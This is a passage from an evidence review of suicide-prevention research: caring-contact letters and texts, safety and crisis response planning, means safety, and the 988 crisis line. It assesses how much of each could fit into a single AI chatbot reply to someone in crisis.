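They also believed the contact had to make no demands. Their patients had already turned down treatment, and could ignore a letter without turning anything down again. One patient threw a letter away, regretted it, and was glad when the next one came. Kerbrat similarly described the military texts as support "not contingent on what the recipient does or does not do."

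The message may also remind people that help exists. Some of Motto's patients were embarrassed about having refused care, and in a new crisis they asked the person who had written to them for help returning to it. If messages work this way, more people should end up in care, but the evidence for that is mixed. The 2020 review found that brief interventions roughly tripled the odds of follow-up care (odds ratio 3.04, 1.79 to 5.17). Homan and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.25, but the confidence interval (0.71 to 7.17) included no effect.

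These trials can't separate the explanations, because each message did several things at once. But Motto's sample letter mentions no crisis service, and software sent the Sydney texts. If both results are real, a message can help without a phone number, and it can help without a person typing it. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* is the protocol for a trial of 510 veterans and service members that is meant to test the explanations more directly, by repeatedly asking participants about feelings such as connectedness, mattering to others and being trapped.

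### Whether this applies to one AI reply

Motto and Bostrom were counting on the effect of many letters. "One such letter was not expected to have much impact," they wrote. One of their patients decided that anyone so persistent must be sincere, which nobody could conclude from a first message. Newer trials still use repetition. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* describes a plan to send 28 to 30 texts over 12 months, including one on each of the first three days.

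A few trials tested a single contact, with mixed results. In the largest trial of a crisis card, with 827 people in Britain, 21.6% of those who received the card harmed themselves again, compared with 18.8% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Homan and colleagues list a single phone call as effective when made one month after discharge, but not at three months. Homan said in a University of Zurich press release that "a single structured session can be effective," but a session with a clinician is a conversation, often more than an hour long.

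The sender also differs. Motto's patients heard from someone who had spent hours listening to them. Even the automated Sydney texts came after treatment at a hospital, from a program that clinicians had explained in person. A chatbot may have no history with the user. It also answers a message that the user sent first, whereas Motto and Bostrom thought it essential that the concerned person initiate the contact. Because a chatbot replies to everyone who writes to it, its reply can't show that someone remembered the user, as an unexpected letter does.

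The trials also tested messages sent after a crisis, usually weeks later. Motto's team waited 30 days before assigning anyone to a group, and by then it had lost track of 223 people or learned that they had died. Of those 223, 35 died by suicide within five years (15.7%), more than three times the rate in either group of the trial. So the trial never tested the letters on the patients in most danger. The Sydney texts began after a month, although Stevens and colleagues note that about a third of repeat attempts happen within the first 30 days. An AI reply arrives during the crisis, when a message could matter most but kind words alone are least likely to be enough.

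These differences rule out some of the wording. "We hope things are going well for you" would be a terrible answer to someone who has just written that they can't stop thinking about ending their life. A chatbot shouldn't claim to have been thinking about the person, or promise to check in tomorrow unless the product will do so.

Other features could carry over to a single AI reply, though no trial has tested them there. Motto's staff wrote briefly, varied their wording and answered what patients had told them, all of which a chatbot can do. Ng, Diamond and colleagues concluded in *Caring contact SMS text messages following suicidal behaviour* that texts are an acceptable way to reach people who have attempted suicide, and that tailoring them to the person's culture and context may make them more useful. A reply can also express concern without conditions. For the person who doesn't want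 to burden their family, it might include this untested sentence: "You deserve help with this, whether or not you feel able to tell your family." This asks for nothing and doesn't imply that the software has feelings or a shared history with the user.

I would include a sentence like that because it adds only one line and there is little sign in the trials that caring messages do harm. But a developer citing the death figures from Motto's trial to support it would be misleading, since those patients were due to receive up to 24 letters.

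The rule against making demands can't apply to the whole reply. Motto could leave every next step to the patient because he was writing to people who had survived the first month and would hear from him again. Someone who may act tonight needs to know what to do now, and "call 988" is a demand. But the reply can still express care without making it depend on the call. "You deserve help with this" is true even for someone who isn't ready to call, whereas "I care about you, so please call" can make that person feel they have let someone down again.

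## Safety planning and how much of it fits in one message

Clinicians often use a safety plan because caring words alone don't tell a person what to do in the next few hours. *Safety Planning Intervention* (Stanley and Brown, 2012) describes a version that many later studies use. Stanley and Brown designed it for places such as emergency departments, where staff typically assessed suicidal patients and sent those who didn't need admission home with a referral. Many patients never followed up. The paper cites estimates that 11% to 50% of people who attempt suicide refuse outpatient treatment or drop out very quickly.

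The reasoning behind safety planning is that a suicidal crisis may be short and the urge to act rises and falls, so something that helps a person hold on for a while can be enough to get them past the worst of it. That applies equally to someone writing to a chatbot. But making the plan takes 20 to 45 minutes of conversation, which is hard to fit into one message.

### What happens in a planning session

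The clinician first asks the patient to describe the recent crisis, including what set it off and how they reacted. Then the two of them work through six steps:

1. Warning signs. The patient names the thoughts, moods, situations or behavior that come just before a crisis. The clinician pushes for specific signs, because a vague one is less likely to prompt the patient to take out the plan.
2. Coping alone. The patient lists things they can do without anyone's help to take their mind off suicide, such as having a shower or playing with a pet. The clinician asks what might get in the way and helps put the easiest or most promising ideas first.
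3. Company and places that distract. The patient picks people who are good company, or places such as a coffee shop. They don't have to tell anyone there that they are suicidal.
4. People to ask for help. At this step the patient does tell someone. The clinician helps them weigh up whom to tell, including whether that person might make the crisis worse.
5. Professionals and services. The plan lists the patient's own clinicians, a local emergency department and a crisis line. The clinician asks what the patient expects to happen if they call, since some people hold back for fear of being hospitalized.
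6. Safer surroundings. The clinician and patient agree on how to limit access to anything the patient might use to harm themselves.

In a later crisis, the patient starts with the first steps of the plan and moves to the next ones if those don't help. Someone who can't stay safe even for a short time should skip the plan and go straight to an emergency department. Patients can also ignore any step they dislike, because the plan shouldn't become another burden.

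The plan uses the patient's own words. Once they have written it, the clinician asks how likely the patient is to use it, works on whatever makes them hesitate, and settles where they will keep it.

Stanley and Brown's example is a 28-year-old father who had just survived a suicide attempt. His warning signs included intense arguments with his girlfriend, and his ways of coping included playing the guitar. He listed a cousin as good company, but named his mother and his Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor as the people he would ask for help. A stranger could have guessed that he should call a relative, but not which relative to call for company and which to call for help.

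A crisis response plan is similar to a safety plan but short enough to fit on an index card. The version that Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2017) tested in *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk* covers warning signs, coping skills, social support and crisis services, but has no step for making the person's surroundings safer. Although the card is shorter than a safety plan, the session may not be shorter. In *Content Analysis of Warning Signs Identified as Part of Crisis Response Planning*, sessions lasted 20 to 60 minutes and began with a request that participants, who had a history of suicidal thoughts, "tell the story" of their most recent episode.

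### The evidence in adults

One of the best-known studies on safety planning, published by Stanley and colleagues in 2018, followed veterans who had visited emergency departments for suicide-related concerns. According to *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, safety planning with follow-up calls roughly halved suicidal behavior over six months compared with usual care, and doubled the odds that a patient attended at least one outpatient mental health visit.

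The study was a cohort comparison, not a randomized trial as that article says, so the patients receiving the two kinds of care may have differed in ways that affected the result. It also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the phone calls. Bryan and colleagues, describing the study's early data, report that staff phoned patients every week until they started outpatient care, an average of 3.7 calls each.

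Bryan and colleagues' own trial was randomized and had no program of follow-up calls, which makes it more informative about a single contact. They enrolled 97 US soldiers who had come for an emergency behavioral health appointment and had recent suicidal ideation or a past attempt. About a third received a "contract for safety," in which the therapist asked whether they could keep themselves safe if they went home. The rest made one of two versions of the crisis response plan. Everyone also got a risk assessment, supportive listening, phone numbers for crisis services and a referral.

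Over six months, 3 of the 65 soldiers with a plan attempted suicide (one died), compared with 5 of the 32 with a contract. Adjusted for dropout, the estimated rates were 5% and 19%. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast attempts accumulated in the two groups, was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.96). Suicidal ideation also fell faster among soldiers with a plan.

The trial makes a large benefit plausible but does not establish one, because the fourfold difference rests on only eight suicide attempts. When the researchers adjusted for the severity of each soldier's suicidal ideation at the start, the confidence interval widened to include no effect (0.06 to 1.18). An exact test on the raw counts gives a P value of about 0.11.

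One version of the plan added a discussion of the soldier's reasons for living. It did no better than the standard version, but the trial was too small to compare the two. The planned sample for that comparison was 360 participants, but the study was suspended and lost a year of recruitment.

A 2021 meta-analysis pooled six studies of safety planning and similar interventions, including both of these, with 3,536 adults. During follow-up, 150 of 2,096 people who made a plan (7.2%) attempted suicide or died by suicide, compared with 198 of 1,440 in the comparison groups (13.8%). The pooled relative risk was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80), and the number needed to treat was 16.

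The true effect is probably smaller. The reviewers rated four of the six studies at high risk of bias, because two did not randomize participants and two assigned them by national identification number. Large studies found a weaker effect (relative risk 0.69) than small ones (0.29), a pattern that often appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. After adjusting for this, the reviewers found a relative risk of 0.71 (0.59 to 0.86). With the same 13.8% rate in the comparison group, the number needed to treat would be about 25.

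The reviewers found no significant effect on suicidal ideation, which O'Connor, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons*, describe as no evidence of effectiveness. The estimate favored planning by 0.69 of a standard deviation, which would be a fairly large benefit. But it came from only three studies with 283 people, and the confidence interval ran from slightly worse than no effect to about twice that benefit (−0.04 to 1.42). These studies therefore can't settle whether planning reduces suicidal thoughts. A stronger effect on behavior would make sense, because a plan is mainly a list of things to do when the thoughts come.

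Clinicians delivered almost all of these interventions in person. In one study, participants received the plan by post, which is closer to a chatbot's message, but the study had data only for people who completed it. Another tested a three-session therapy. As in the reviews of brief interventions by Homan and colleagues, a pooled result can cover interventions much more intensive than its label suggests.

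*Safety planning interventions to address suicidality in adults* (Rainbow, Russell and Melia, 2025) reviewed how researchers had studied safety planning. It covered 20 studies, of which 10 were randomized, seven involved mainly veterans and four took place online. The results generally favored planning, including for suicidal ideation, but some studies tested the plan alone while others added follow-up or further treatment. The studies also measured different outcomes in different ways, and only three drew on a theory of why a plan should work. It is therefore hard to tell which part of the plan is worth putting in a message.

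Reviews suggest that follow-up matters. In an overview of 23 systematic reviews on hospital patients, Quinlivan and colleagues (2025) found that brief interventions, especially those with both safety planning and follow-up, were the most consistently linked to fewer suicide attempts. Results for remote contact alone were mixed. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a narrative review, likewise reports that planning appeared to work better as part of wider care than alone. Neither review shows how the same patients would fare with a plan alone compared with a plan and follow-up calls.

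### Adolescents

The case for safety planning is much weaker for young people. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found ten studies of safety planning as a standalone treatment, with 1,002 participants whose average age was 15. In the five studies they could pool, planning had no significant association with suicidal ideation, suicidal behavior, suicide attempts or return visits to hospital.

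The relative risk for attempts was 1.03, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 8.88, so these studies can't show whether planning prevents most attempts, has no effect, or makes them far more common. SickKids' *Study investigates efficacy of safety planning interventions for suicide prevention*, a news release from the Toronto hospital that led the review, reports that most of the studies were small US pilots. Jeffrey Bridge, one of the researchers, suggests in the release that plans may need to be adapted for young people or combined with other support.

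A single reply could suggest involving family. In a randomized trial described in the article on youth in emergency departments, a crisis intervention that involved families and included safety planning raised the share of young patients who received follow-up care from 76% to 92%. Stanley and Brown advise letting adolescents help decide which adults belong on the plan, because relatives they often fight with may be poor choices. A chatbot that may be talking to a fourteen-year-old should therefore suggest "an adult you trust" and not assume this means a parent.

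### Planning by chat, or alone

*Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth* (Gorka, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 51 adolescents aged 14 to 18 with recent suicidal ideation to make a crisis response plan by typed chat, make one in person, or fill in a safety plan on their own.

Two weeks later, about 40% of participants no longer reported suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between groups. Suicidal ideation became less severe in the chat and self-guided groups but not in the in-person group. Participants found all three formats acceptable and rated the chat more appropriate than the self-guided plan. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), where Gorka works, adds that adolescents in the chat group were more likely to use their plan than those who had made one in person.

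The trial can't show that text-based planning helps suicidal teenagers, although the medical center's announcement presents the results that way. It had roughly 17 people per group and no group without a plan, and suicidal thoughts often ease within two weeks anyway. It does show that adolescents will make a plan by typing, which removes one objection to doing it with a chatbot. But in this trial a trained therapist ran each chat for 30 minutes to an hour, according to its listing on MedPath.

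The self-guided group came closer to planning without a helper, but a therapist first interviewed them about their suicide risk, listened supportively and gave them crisis resources. They then spent about ten minutes on a worksheet by themselves. Their suicidal ideation also became less severe, which hints that people may get some of the benefit when they plan alone. The improvement could equally be due to the interview or the passing of time.

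In ED-SAFE, a larger study of adults in US emergency departments, patients filled in their own safety plans on paper. *ReachCare Mobile Apps for Patients Experiencing Suicidality in the Emergency Department* reports that the intervention led to 28% fewer suicide attempts in the following year. But staff then phoned patients and a family member over 12 months, partly to improve the plan. The study also compared successive periods instead of randomizing patients, so other changes over time may have contributed.

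*Electronic, Self-Guided Safety Plan in Adolescents (2025)* registers a more direct test, Project SAFER, which aims to reach adolescents who avoid telling parents or clinicians about suicidal thoughts because of shame or fear of hospitalization. According to Syfrah, a site that lists clinical trials, what appears to be the same study compares a self-guided plan with educational material about suicide and follows participants for three months. If the plan helps, that would be better evidence for automated planning than any result from a clinic, although filling in a plan takes more effort than reading a reply.

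### Putting distance between a person and danger

Means safety is putting time or distance between a person in crisis and anything they could use to harm themselves. It deserves separate treatment because it doesn't depend on the person feeling better. If the urge to act rises and falls, an obstacle that lasts until the urge subsides may prevent an attempt even when nothing else has changed. Stanley and Brown consider the risk greater when someone has a specific plan and the means close at hand, but they recommend means safety for patients without one too.

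In a session, the clinician raises access to lethal means last because, according to Stanley and Brown, people may be more willing to discuss it once they have seen that they have other options. The clinician asks what the patient might use, and together they decide how to put it out of reach and for how long, such as two weeks or a month. Someone else should take charge of the most dangerous items, since asking patients to hand them over would mean handling them, which may increase the risk. Stanley and Brown also warn that limiting access to one thing doesn't guarantee safety, since a person may turn to another.

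Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on means safety counseling. The plan in Bryan and colleagues' trial didn't include this counseling, so it can't explain their result, and studies of the full safety plan don't measure its effect separately. In the article on youth in emergency departments, patients who felt less able to use key parts of a plan, including limiting access to means and calling a crisis line, later made more suicide attempts. But those patients may have been more unwell to begin with.

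In a single reply, an AI can address nearby means of self-harm with one general sentence, though no trial has tested it: "If there's anything near you that you might use to hurt yourself, please move away from it, or ask someone you trust to take it away for now." Asking what the person might use and then arranging for someone to remove it takes more than one message.

Several choices in that sentence follow from the clinical advice. "Anything" covers whatever the person has in mind without naming a method they may not have considered. "Move away from it" avoids asking someone alone and in distress to pick up something dangerous. "For now" makes the step temporary, which may be easier to accept than giving something up for good. The sentence also works if nobody answers.

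A safety plan sent in a single message is weak because it leaves everything to someone who may not want to be safe. A clinician can notice reluctance and negotiate a smaller step, but the reply can't adapt this way, so it can only make the first step small.

### Which steps fit in one reply

The table sorts the steps of a safety plan by what a single reply can do with them. The sorting is a judgment, since no trial has tested the steps separately in automated messages.

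| Part of the plan | In one reply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Cannot do it | The person's history, and time before the crisis to use it |
| Coping alone | Can invite it | Knowing what works for this person and what would get in the way |
| Company and places that distract | Can invite it | Choosing a real person or place |
| People to ask for help | Can invite it | Weighing whether telling a particular person is wise |
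| Professionals and services | Can deliver a crisis line and an emergency instruction, if it knows the country | The person's own clinician, and a talk about their fears |
| Safer surroundings | Can deliver one general sentence | Agreeing on who does what, and for how long |

The list of warning signs is the easiest part of a safety plan to leave out of a single message. It helps a person act before the next crisis, and someone who has just written that they can't stop thinking about ending their life is already in crisis.

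In a single message, prompting the person to remember something that has helped before is better than listing coping ideas. For example, the reply could say, "If something has helped you get through a night like this before, even a little, try it now." Stanley and Brown write that a list of strategies from the clinician alone is "unlikely to be helpful," because the clinician doesn't know what appeals to the patient, and the same is true of a chatbot's list. Specific suggestions can still be useful. Some of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed used a coping skill that a chatbot had suggested, but they had a whole conversation in which to find one that suited them.

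The step about company and places may be the most useful one for the person who doesn't want to put this on their family. Stanley and Brown list being around people and telling them about the crisis as separate steps, so a reply can suggest the easier one: "You can be around other people tonight without explaining anything." That might mean going to a café or watching a film with a friend. The reply shouldn't assume that home is the right place.

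A reply can also suggest telling someone, but more tentatively, because it can't help the person choose whom to tell. In a session, the clinician would ask whether the person's mother or sister, for example, is likely to stay calm. Without that discussion, a reply that says "call your mom" might send the person to someone who reacts badly.

Emergency help loses less in a single message than any other part of the safety plan, because the instruction for someone who can't stay safe is the same for every patient. Stanley and Brown tell clinicians to let it override all the other steps. A reply can give this instruction correctly without discussing it first, although the person may still need persuading to follow it.

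### What is lost without a partner and a follow-up call

In Bryan and colleagues' trial, soldiers in the control group received supportive listening, crisis numbers and a referral, which is roughly what a good single reply tries to offer. The other soldiers also worked with someone to identify their own warning signs, coping skills and supporters. If the trial's result is real, that joint work made the difference, and a single reply mostly can't do it. The trial doesn't show that the control group's care was useless, because every group received it.

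The other support for working together comes mainly from clinical experience and interviews. O'Connor and colleagues combined ten qualitative studies with 243 participants, about half of them clinicians and other staff. Participants generally valued safety planning, and the findings suggest that it works better when the clinician treats the plan as a joint effort built around the person. The reviewers also cite early evidence linking more complete and personal plans to less suicidal behavior and fewer hospital stays. This link could partly reflect the patients, since someone able to write a detailed plan may already be coping better. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention similarly advises that a plan is most effective when a person makes it with someone who understands its goals and components.

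In a follow-up call, the caller can find out that the patient never used the plan, or that the friend listed on it has moved away, and help change it. A single reply can't be corrected this way. If it suggests being around people and everyone the person knows is asleep, the chatbot has no later chance to suggest something else.

It would be a mistake to make up for this by asking for a promise, such as "Promise me you'll stay safe tonight," which is a short form of a contract for safety. Stanley and Brown found no evidence that such contracts prevent suicidal behavior, and they warn that patients may hide their intentions to avoid disappointing the clinician. A promise also tells the person only what not to do. If the chat can continue, it could discourage them from coming back an hour later to say things have gotten worse.

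A chatbot that can continue the conversation would do better to offer to write a plan with the person. The offer should come after any emergency instruction and be easy to decline. It may also have to wait, because clinicians usually make these plans after the worst has passed, for use if suicidal thoughts return. O'Connor and colleagues call for more research on what it is like to use a plan during acute distress, which is when a chatbot's first reply would arrive. If someone may act tonight, suggesting one thing they can do in the next ten minutes is more useful than starting a plan they may never finish.

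## What crisis lines do for the people who reach them

How much a crisis line's number helps depends on the service that answers it. In the United States that service is 988, a network of more than 200 independent centers overseen by the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). The three-digit number replaced a ten-digit one in July 2022. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that the volume of calls, texts and chats in March 2026 was nearly 50% higher than two years earlier.

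### From dialing to reaching a counselor

A caller first hears a recorded menu, with options such as Spanish or the separate Veterans Crisis Line, and then hold music while the system finds a counselor. According to 988 Lifeline's guide for users, the counselor asks whether the caller is safe, listens, and suggests resources that may help. Texts and chats start more slowly because the user must first accept terms of service and fill in a short survey. In a chat, the counselor also asks about the person's feelings, social situation and any thoughts of suicide, and 988 Lifeline says they will make a safety plan together if necessary.

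Someone who makes a disclosure to a chatbot may also prefer typing to a counselor, but that can mean a longer wait than calling. From July 2022 to September 2025, monthly average waits ranged from 31 to 39 seconds for calls, 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes for chats, and 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. These waits are measured from when the system sends the contact to a center, so they exclude the recorded menu and the pre-chat survey.

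If no local counselor answers a call within two minutes, or a text or chat within five, the system generally passes it to a national backup center, where counselors know less about services near the person. In September 2025, local centers answered about 83% of calls but only 43% of texts and 39% of chats.

Counselors answered about 90% of the calls that got past the menu that month. *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, a report from OES, a federal evaluation team, covers the four months before August 2023. Callers abandoned 44% of calls before the system had sent them to a center, and 11% of the rest while waiting for a counselor, so only about half of all calls reached a counselor. The share of people who got through was probably higher, because many called more than once.

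SAMHSA and OES then tested whether a revised greeting would keep people on the line. They shortened the recorded message by about ten seconds, used a more conversational voice, explained more clearly what was happening and chose calmer music. For four weeks, they randomly assigned callers to one of the two versions using the last four digits of their phone numbers. The analysis covered 393,789 calls.

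With the new greeting, the share of calls that got past the menu was 1.0 percentage point higher (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.5), and the share that reached a counselor was 0.7 points higher (0.1 to 1.3), or about one more for every 143 calls. OES estimates that this would add up to 36,000 calls a year. Some of those callers might have phoned back anyway. Within 24 hours of a first call, the share of callers who had reached a counselor by phone was 0.5 points higher with the new greeting, but the confidence interval included no effect (−0.15 to 1.1).

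The result is also less certain than the size of the trial suggests. The new greeting made callers about 4 percentage points more likely to press 1 for the Veterans Crisis Line, some of them probably by mistake. The main analysis left out everyone who pressed 1, because the 988 data don't show what happened to those calls. The greeting therefore changed which calls the researchers counted, and that change was larger than the effect they were measuring. Even if the result is correct, the new greeting would have cut the share of calls abandoned in the menu only from about 44% to 43%.

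### How often counselors send emergency services

Many people hesitate to call because they fear that police will come or that a hospital will hold them against their will. A counselor who thinks someone is in danger talks with that person about emergency services and may ask for more contact details. According to the crisis center Northwest Human Services' *988 Frequently Asked Questions*, fewer than 2% of calls need emergency services, and most of those callers agree to them. A 2024 white paper cited in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* also found that involuntary rescues are rare.

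The 2% figure is a share of all callers, including people who are lonely or calling about someone else, so the rate among callers about to attempt suicide must be higher. And 2% of the roughly 460,000 calls in September 2025 would still be about 9,200 calls. People who aren't sent an ambulance or police car may still be visited by a mobile crisis team. NRI (2025) reports that in one state, the crisis center resolved 78% of contacts itself, while 21% of people needed a mobile crisis team.

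Critics argue that even a rare unwanted visit from emergency services can be frightening or dangerous. Defenders can point out that counselors often avoid such visits by working with the caller. Gould cites an earlier study of callers at imminent risk, in which counselors were more likely to reduce the danger without emergency services when the caller was more engaged. A chatbot can truthfully say that most contacts involve only a conversation, but it can't promise that nobody will come.

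### What suicidal callers said about their calls

In the 2025 study, Gould and her colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called 12 of the network's centers between April 2020 and August 2021, before the number changed to 988. They chose centers of different sizes in each region of the country. At the end of a call, the counselor asked callers whether researchers could contact them. An interviewer from outside the center phoned an average of 13 days later, and each participant received $50.

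| Question | A lot | A little | No effect | Made things worse | Not at risk of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the call help you? | 71.7% | 26.0% | 1.6% | 0.7% | Not an option |
| To what extent did it stop you from killing yourself? | 69.6% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 0% | 10.1% |

Adding the first two columns gives the study's headline results: 97.7% said the call helped, and 88.1% said it stopped them from killing themselves. Excluding the people who said the question didn't apply to them raises the second figure to 98%.

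The main problem is that there was no comparison group. The urge to act rises and falls, so someone who would have survived anyway may sincerely credit the call. The answers suggest that this happened. When asked how likely they had been to act on their thoughts when they called, 111 people chose "not at all likely." At least 57 of them must also have said that the call stopped them from killing themselves, because too few people gave other answers to account for everyone who said so. They may have been expressing gratitude more than judging what would have happened without the call.

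The selection of interviewees also biases the results in the crisis line's favor. Counselors did not approach callers who needed emergency services, so the sample leaves out many of those in most danger and anyone angry about an unwanted rescue. Callers who hung up early were never asked to take part, and counselors may have preferred to ask callers who seemed satisfied. Of the 1,169 people counselors asked, 77% agreed to be contacted. The researchers interviewed 437 of the 620 eligible people they tried to reach.

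The results cover a little over half of the people whom counselors approached. Even if all the others had found the call useless, about 53% of those approached would have found it helpful. Refusals and missed calls therefore can't account for this result, although callers whom nobody approached might have answered differently.

A good experience also didn't mean the crisis was over. By the time of the interview, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again, including about half of those who had been extremely likely to act when they called and 28% of those who had been not at all likely to.

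The callers also rated the counselor on connection (such as listening, empathizing and making them feel welcome), working through problems together, and attention to safety (including exploring suicidal thoughts, judging the risk accurately and finding reasons for living). Higher ratings on all three were associated with better outcomes. For example, each extra point for connection was associated with 2.09 times the odds of saying that the call helped a lot instead of a little, and 0.76 times the odds of suicidal thoughts coming back.

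Gould and her colleagues accept that callers may have rated counselors kindly simply because they found the calls helpful, but find it notable that the ratings also correlated with whether suicidal thoughts returned. This correlation is somewhat stronger evidence, though each caller still reported both in the same interview.

Among callers who had made a plan for a future crisis, 73.4% said the call did a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of those without a plan. About half of the callers received a referral to mental health services, but this was not significantly related to any outcome. If these associations reflect real effects, most of the benefit comes from the conversation rather than the referral.

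Results for typed conversations are less positive. In earlier studies that Gould and her colleagues summarize, two-thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat found it helpful, and nearly half were less suicidal by the end. At Crisis Text Line, a separate US service, nearly 90% of texters found the conversation helpful, and nearly half of the suicidal ones felt less suicidal. These answers came from automated surveys, and people may be franker with a form than with an interviewer, so the gap between phone and chat may not be real.

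Evidence from the United Kingdom is similar. In an online survey, people who had contacted Samaritans, the national helpline there, reported feeling less alone, afraid and anxious afterwards, and having more hope and more desire to live. The study has the same weakness as the American ones, because people who had a bad call may not have wanted to fill in a survey.

### Suicide deaths since 988 began

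Counting deaths avoids relying on callers' opinions. In an April 2026 research letter in the medical journal JAMA, Patel, Liu and Jena compared suicides among people aged 15 to 34 since the launch of 988 with the number predicted from earlier trends. As AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) explains, they fitted a statistical model to death records from 1999 until the launch, then extended the long-term trend and seasonal pattern to the end of 2024. The model projected 39,901 deaths. The records showed 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, or 11.0% (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

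That interval doesn't cover the main uncertainty, which is whether the old trend would have continued without 988. According to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), the suicide rate in this age group rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then fell to about 15. A model fitted to a long rise projects a further rise, so any improvement after 2022 would look like an effect of whatever began that year.

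Around 2022, the pandemic was also ending, and schools and faith communities were introducing prevention programs, according to *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald. The report quotes Jonathan Singer, a professor of social work, as saying that "we don't have a good explanation as to why" youth suicides fell.

The researchers made several checks:

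- They left the pandemic years out of the model, and deaths were still below the projection. This makes it less likely that deaths were just falling back from a pandemic peak.
- Deaths from cancer did not change, so young adults were not simply becoming healthier in general.
- Young people in England had no similar fall in suicides. England already had a crisis line but did not change it in those years. This argues against an international cause, though not against an American one.
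- Among Americans aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, suicides were 4.5% below the projection.

The last result only partly supports the case for 988. If something unrelated to 988 lowered suicides by 4.5% at every age, the unexplained drop among young people would be about 6.5%, or 2,600 deaths. Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages together. Picking a group after seeing the overall result makes a chance finding more likely, but young adults are a reasonable group to pick because they took up 988 the most.

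The comparison between states has attracted the most attention. Suicides among young people were 18.2% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146.2%), and 10.6% below it in the ten where answered calls rose least (by 23.6%). We would expect this pattern if more calls prevented more deaths.

But the states with little growth in calls are hard to explain. A straight line through the two groups implies that a state with no extra calls would still have had about 9% fewer deaths than projected. Most of the national drop would then have some other cause, unless 988 worked in ways that the number of answered calls doesn't capture, such as texting. The remaining states don't fit well either. For the national drop to be 11.0%, they must have averaged a smaller drop than the ten states with the least growth in calls, unless the groups' separate projections don't add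 up to the national one.

States with high uptake may also differ in other ways. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher, told Scientific American that they may be investing more in suicide prevention generally.

The launch of 988 probably prevented some deaths, but these data can't show how many. The launch came with $1.5 billion to expand the centers and their workforce, so the letter estimates the combined effect of a shorter number and a larger service. It doesn't show how much one call lowers one person's risk.

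### What critics say, and the replies

*Crisis Lines*, a policy review written around the time of the change to 988, calls the evidence for crisis lines weak and mostly limited to satisfaction and short-term distress. It reports that people who call the Veterans Crisis Line have a higher risk of suicidal behavior and suicide than other veterans in the same health system for up to a year after the call. People call because they are in danger, so the higher risk doesn't mean that calling harms them, but it does mean that they still need care afterward. The review found that only about 33% to 42% of callers followed through on a referral. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* is more favorable and cites some evidence that crisis lines prevent suicide.

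Much of the weakness is hard to avoid, because researchers can't ethically leave suicidal people's calls unanswered to create a comparison group. The randomized trial of counselor training partly addresses this problem. Callers more often became less suicidal during the call when they spoke to a trained counselor, and training shouldn't have had that effect if the conversation made no difference.

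The share of calls answered also varies by state, from about 57% to 100% in September 2025, according to GAO. Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* (2026) reports that Georgia's record on answering calls fell sharply starting in March 2025. Backup centers answer some of the calls that local centers miss, but they can't solve the staff shortage. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* reports that 71% of centers responding to a SAMHSA survey had staffing problems. It adds that centers lack meaningful data on what happens to people after a contact, so they can learn little from the outcomes.

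Another criticism is that local services did not grow along with 988. HealthDay's *Crisis Services Haven't Adapted To New 988 Suicide Hotline* (2025) describes a study of mental health facilities between November 2021 and June 2023. The share with emergency walk-in services fell from 32% to 29%, and the share with mobile crisis teams fell from 22% to 21%. The share offering peer support, from people who have been through similar crises, grew from 39% to 42%. Counselors can't refer callers to services their area lacks, though most contacts don't need those services immediately. The study also ended less than a year after 988 launched, so it may not describe local services in 2026.

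Critics also objected when the government closed 988's dedicated option for LGBTQ+ young people in July 2025. Contacts had grown from 1,752 in the option's first month to 69,571 in its last full month. SAMHSA said the option had used up its funding and that 988 would focus on everyone seeking help. But a general line may not reach the same people. *Crisis Lines* cites a study in which nearly half of callers to an LGBTQ+ youth line said they would not have contacted any other kind of line.

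The 988 option for LGBTQ+ youth returned at the end of September 2026, after lawmakers and advocates pressed the government to spend $33.1 million that Congress had provided, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (2026). The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026) raises doubts about what transgender callers can expect from it. A chatbot needs current information before it mentions the option, because a model trained on data from the 14-month gap may have learned that the option no longer exists.

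## Getting a person from the reply to the crisis line

Many people who see a crisis line's number don't expect to contact it. In a randomized trial on an app called Koko, automated messages showed crisis services to users as soon as their posts suggested they were in danger. Only 21.8% of those asked said they were "very likely" to try the services. This trial is about as close as existing research gets to the referral in a single AI reply.

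### Barrier messages on a peer support app

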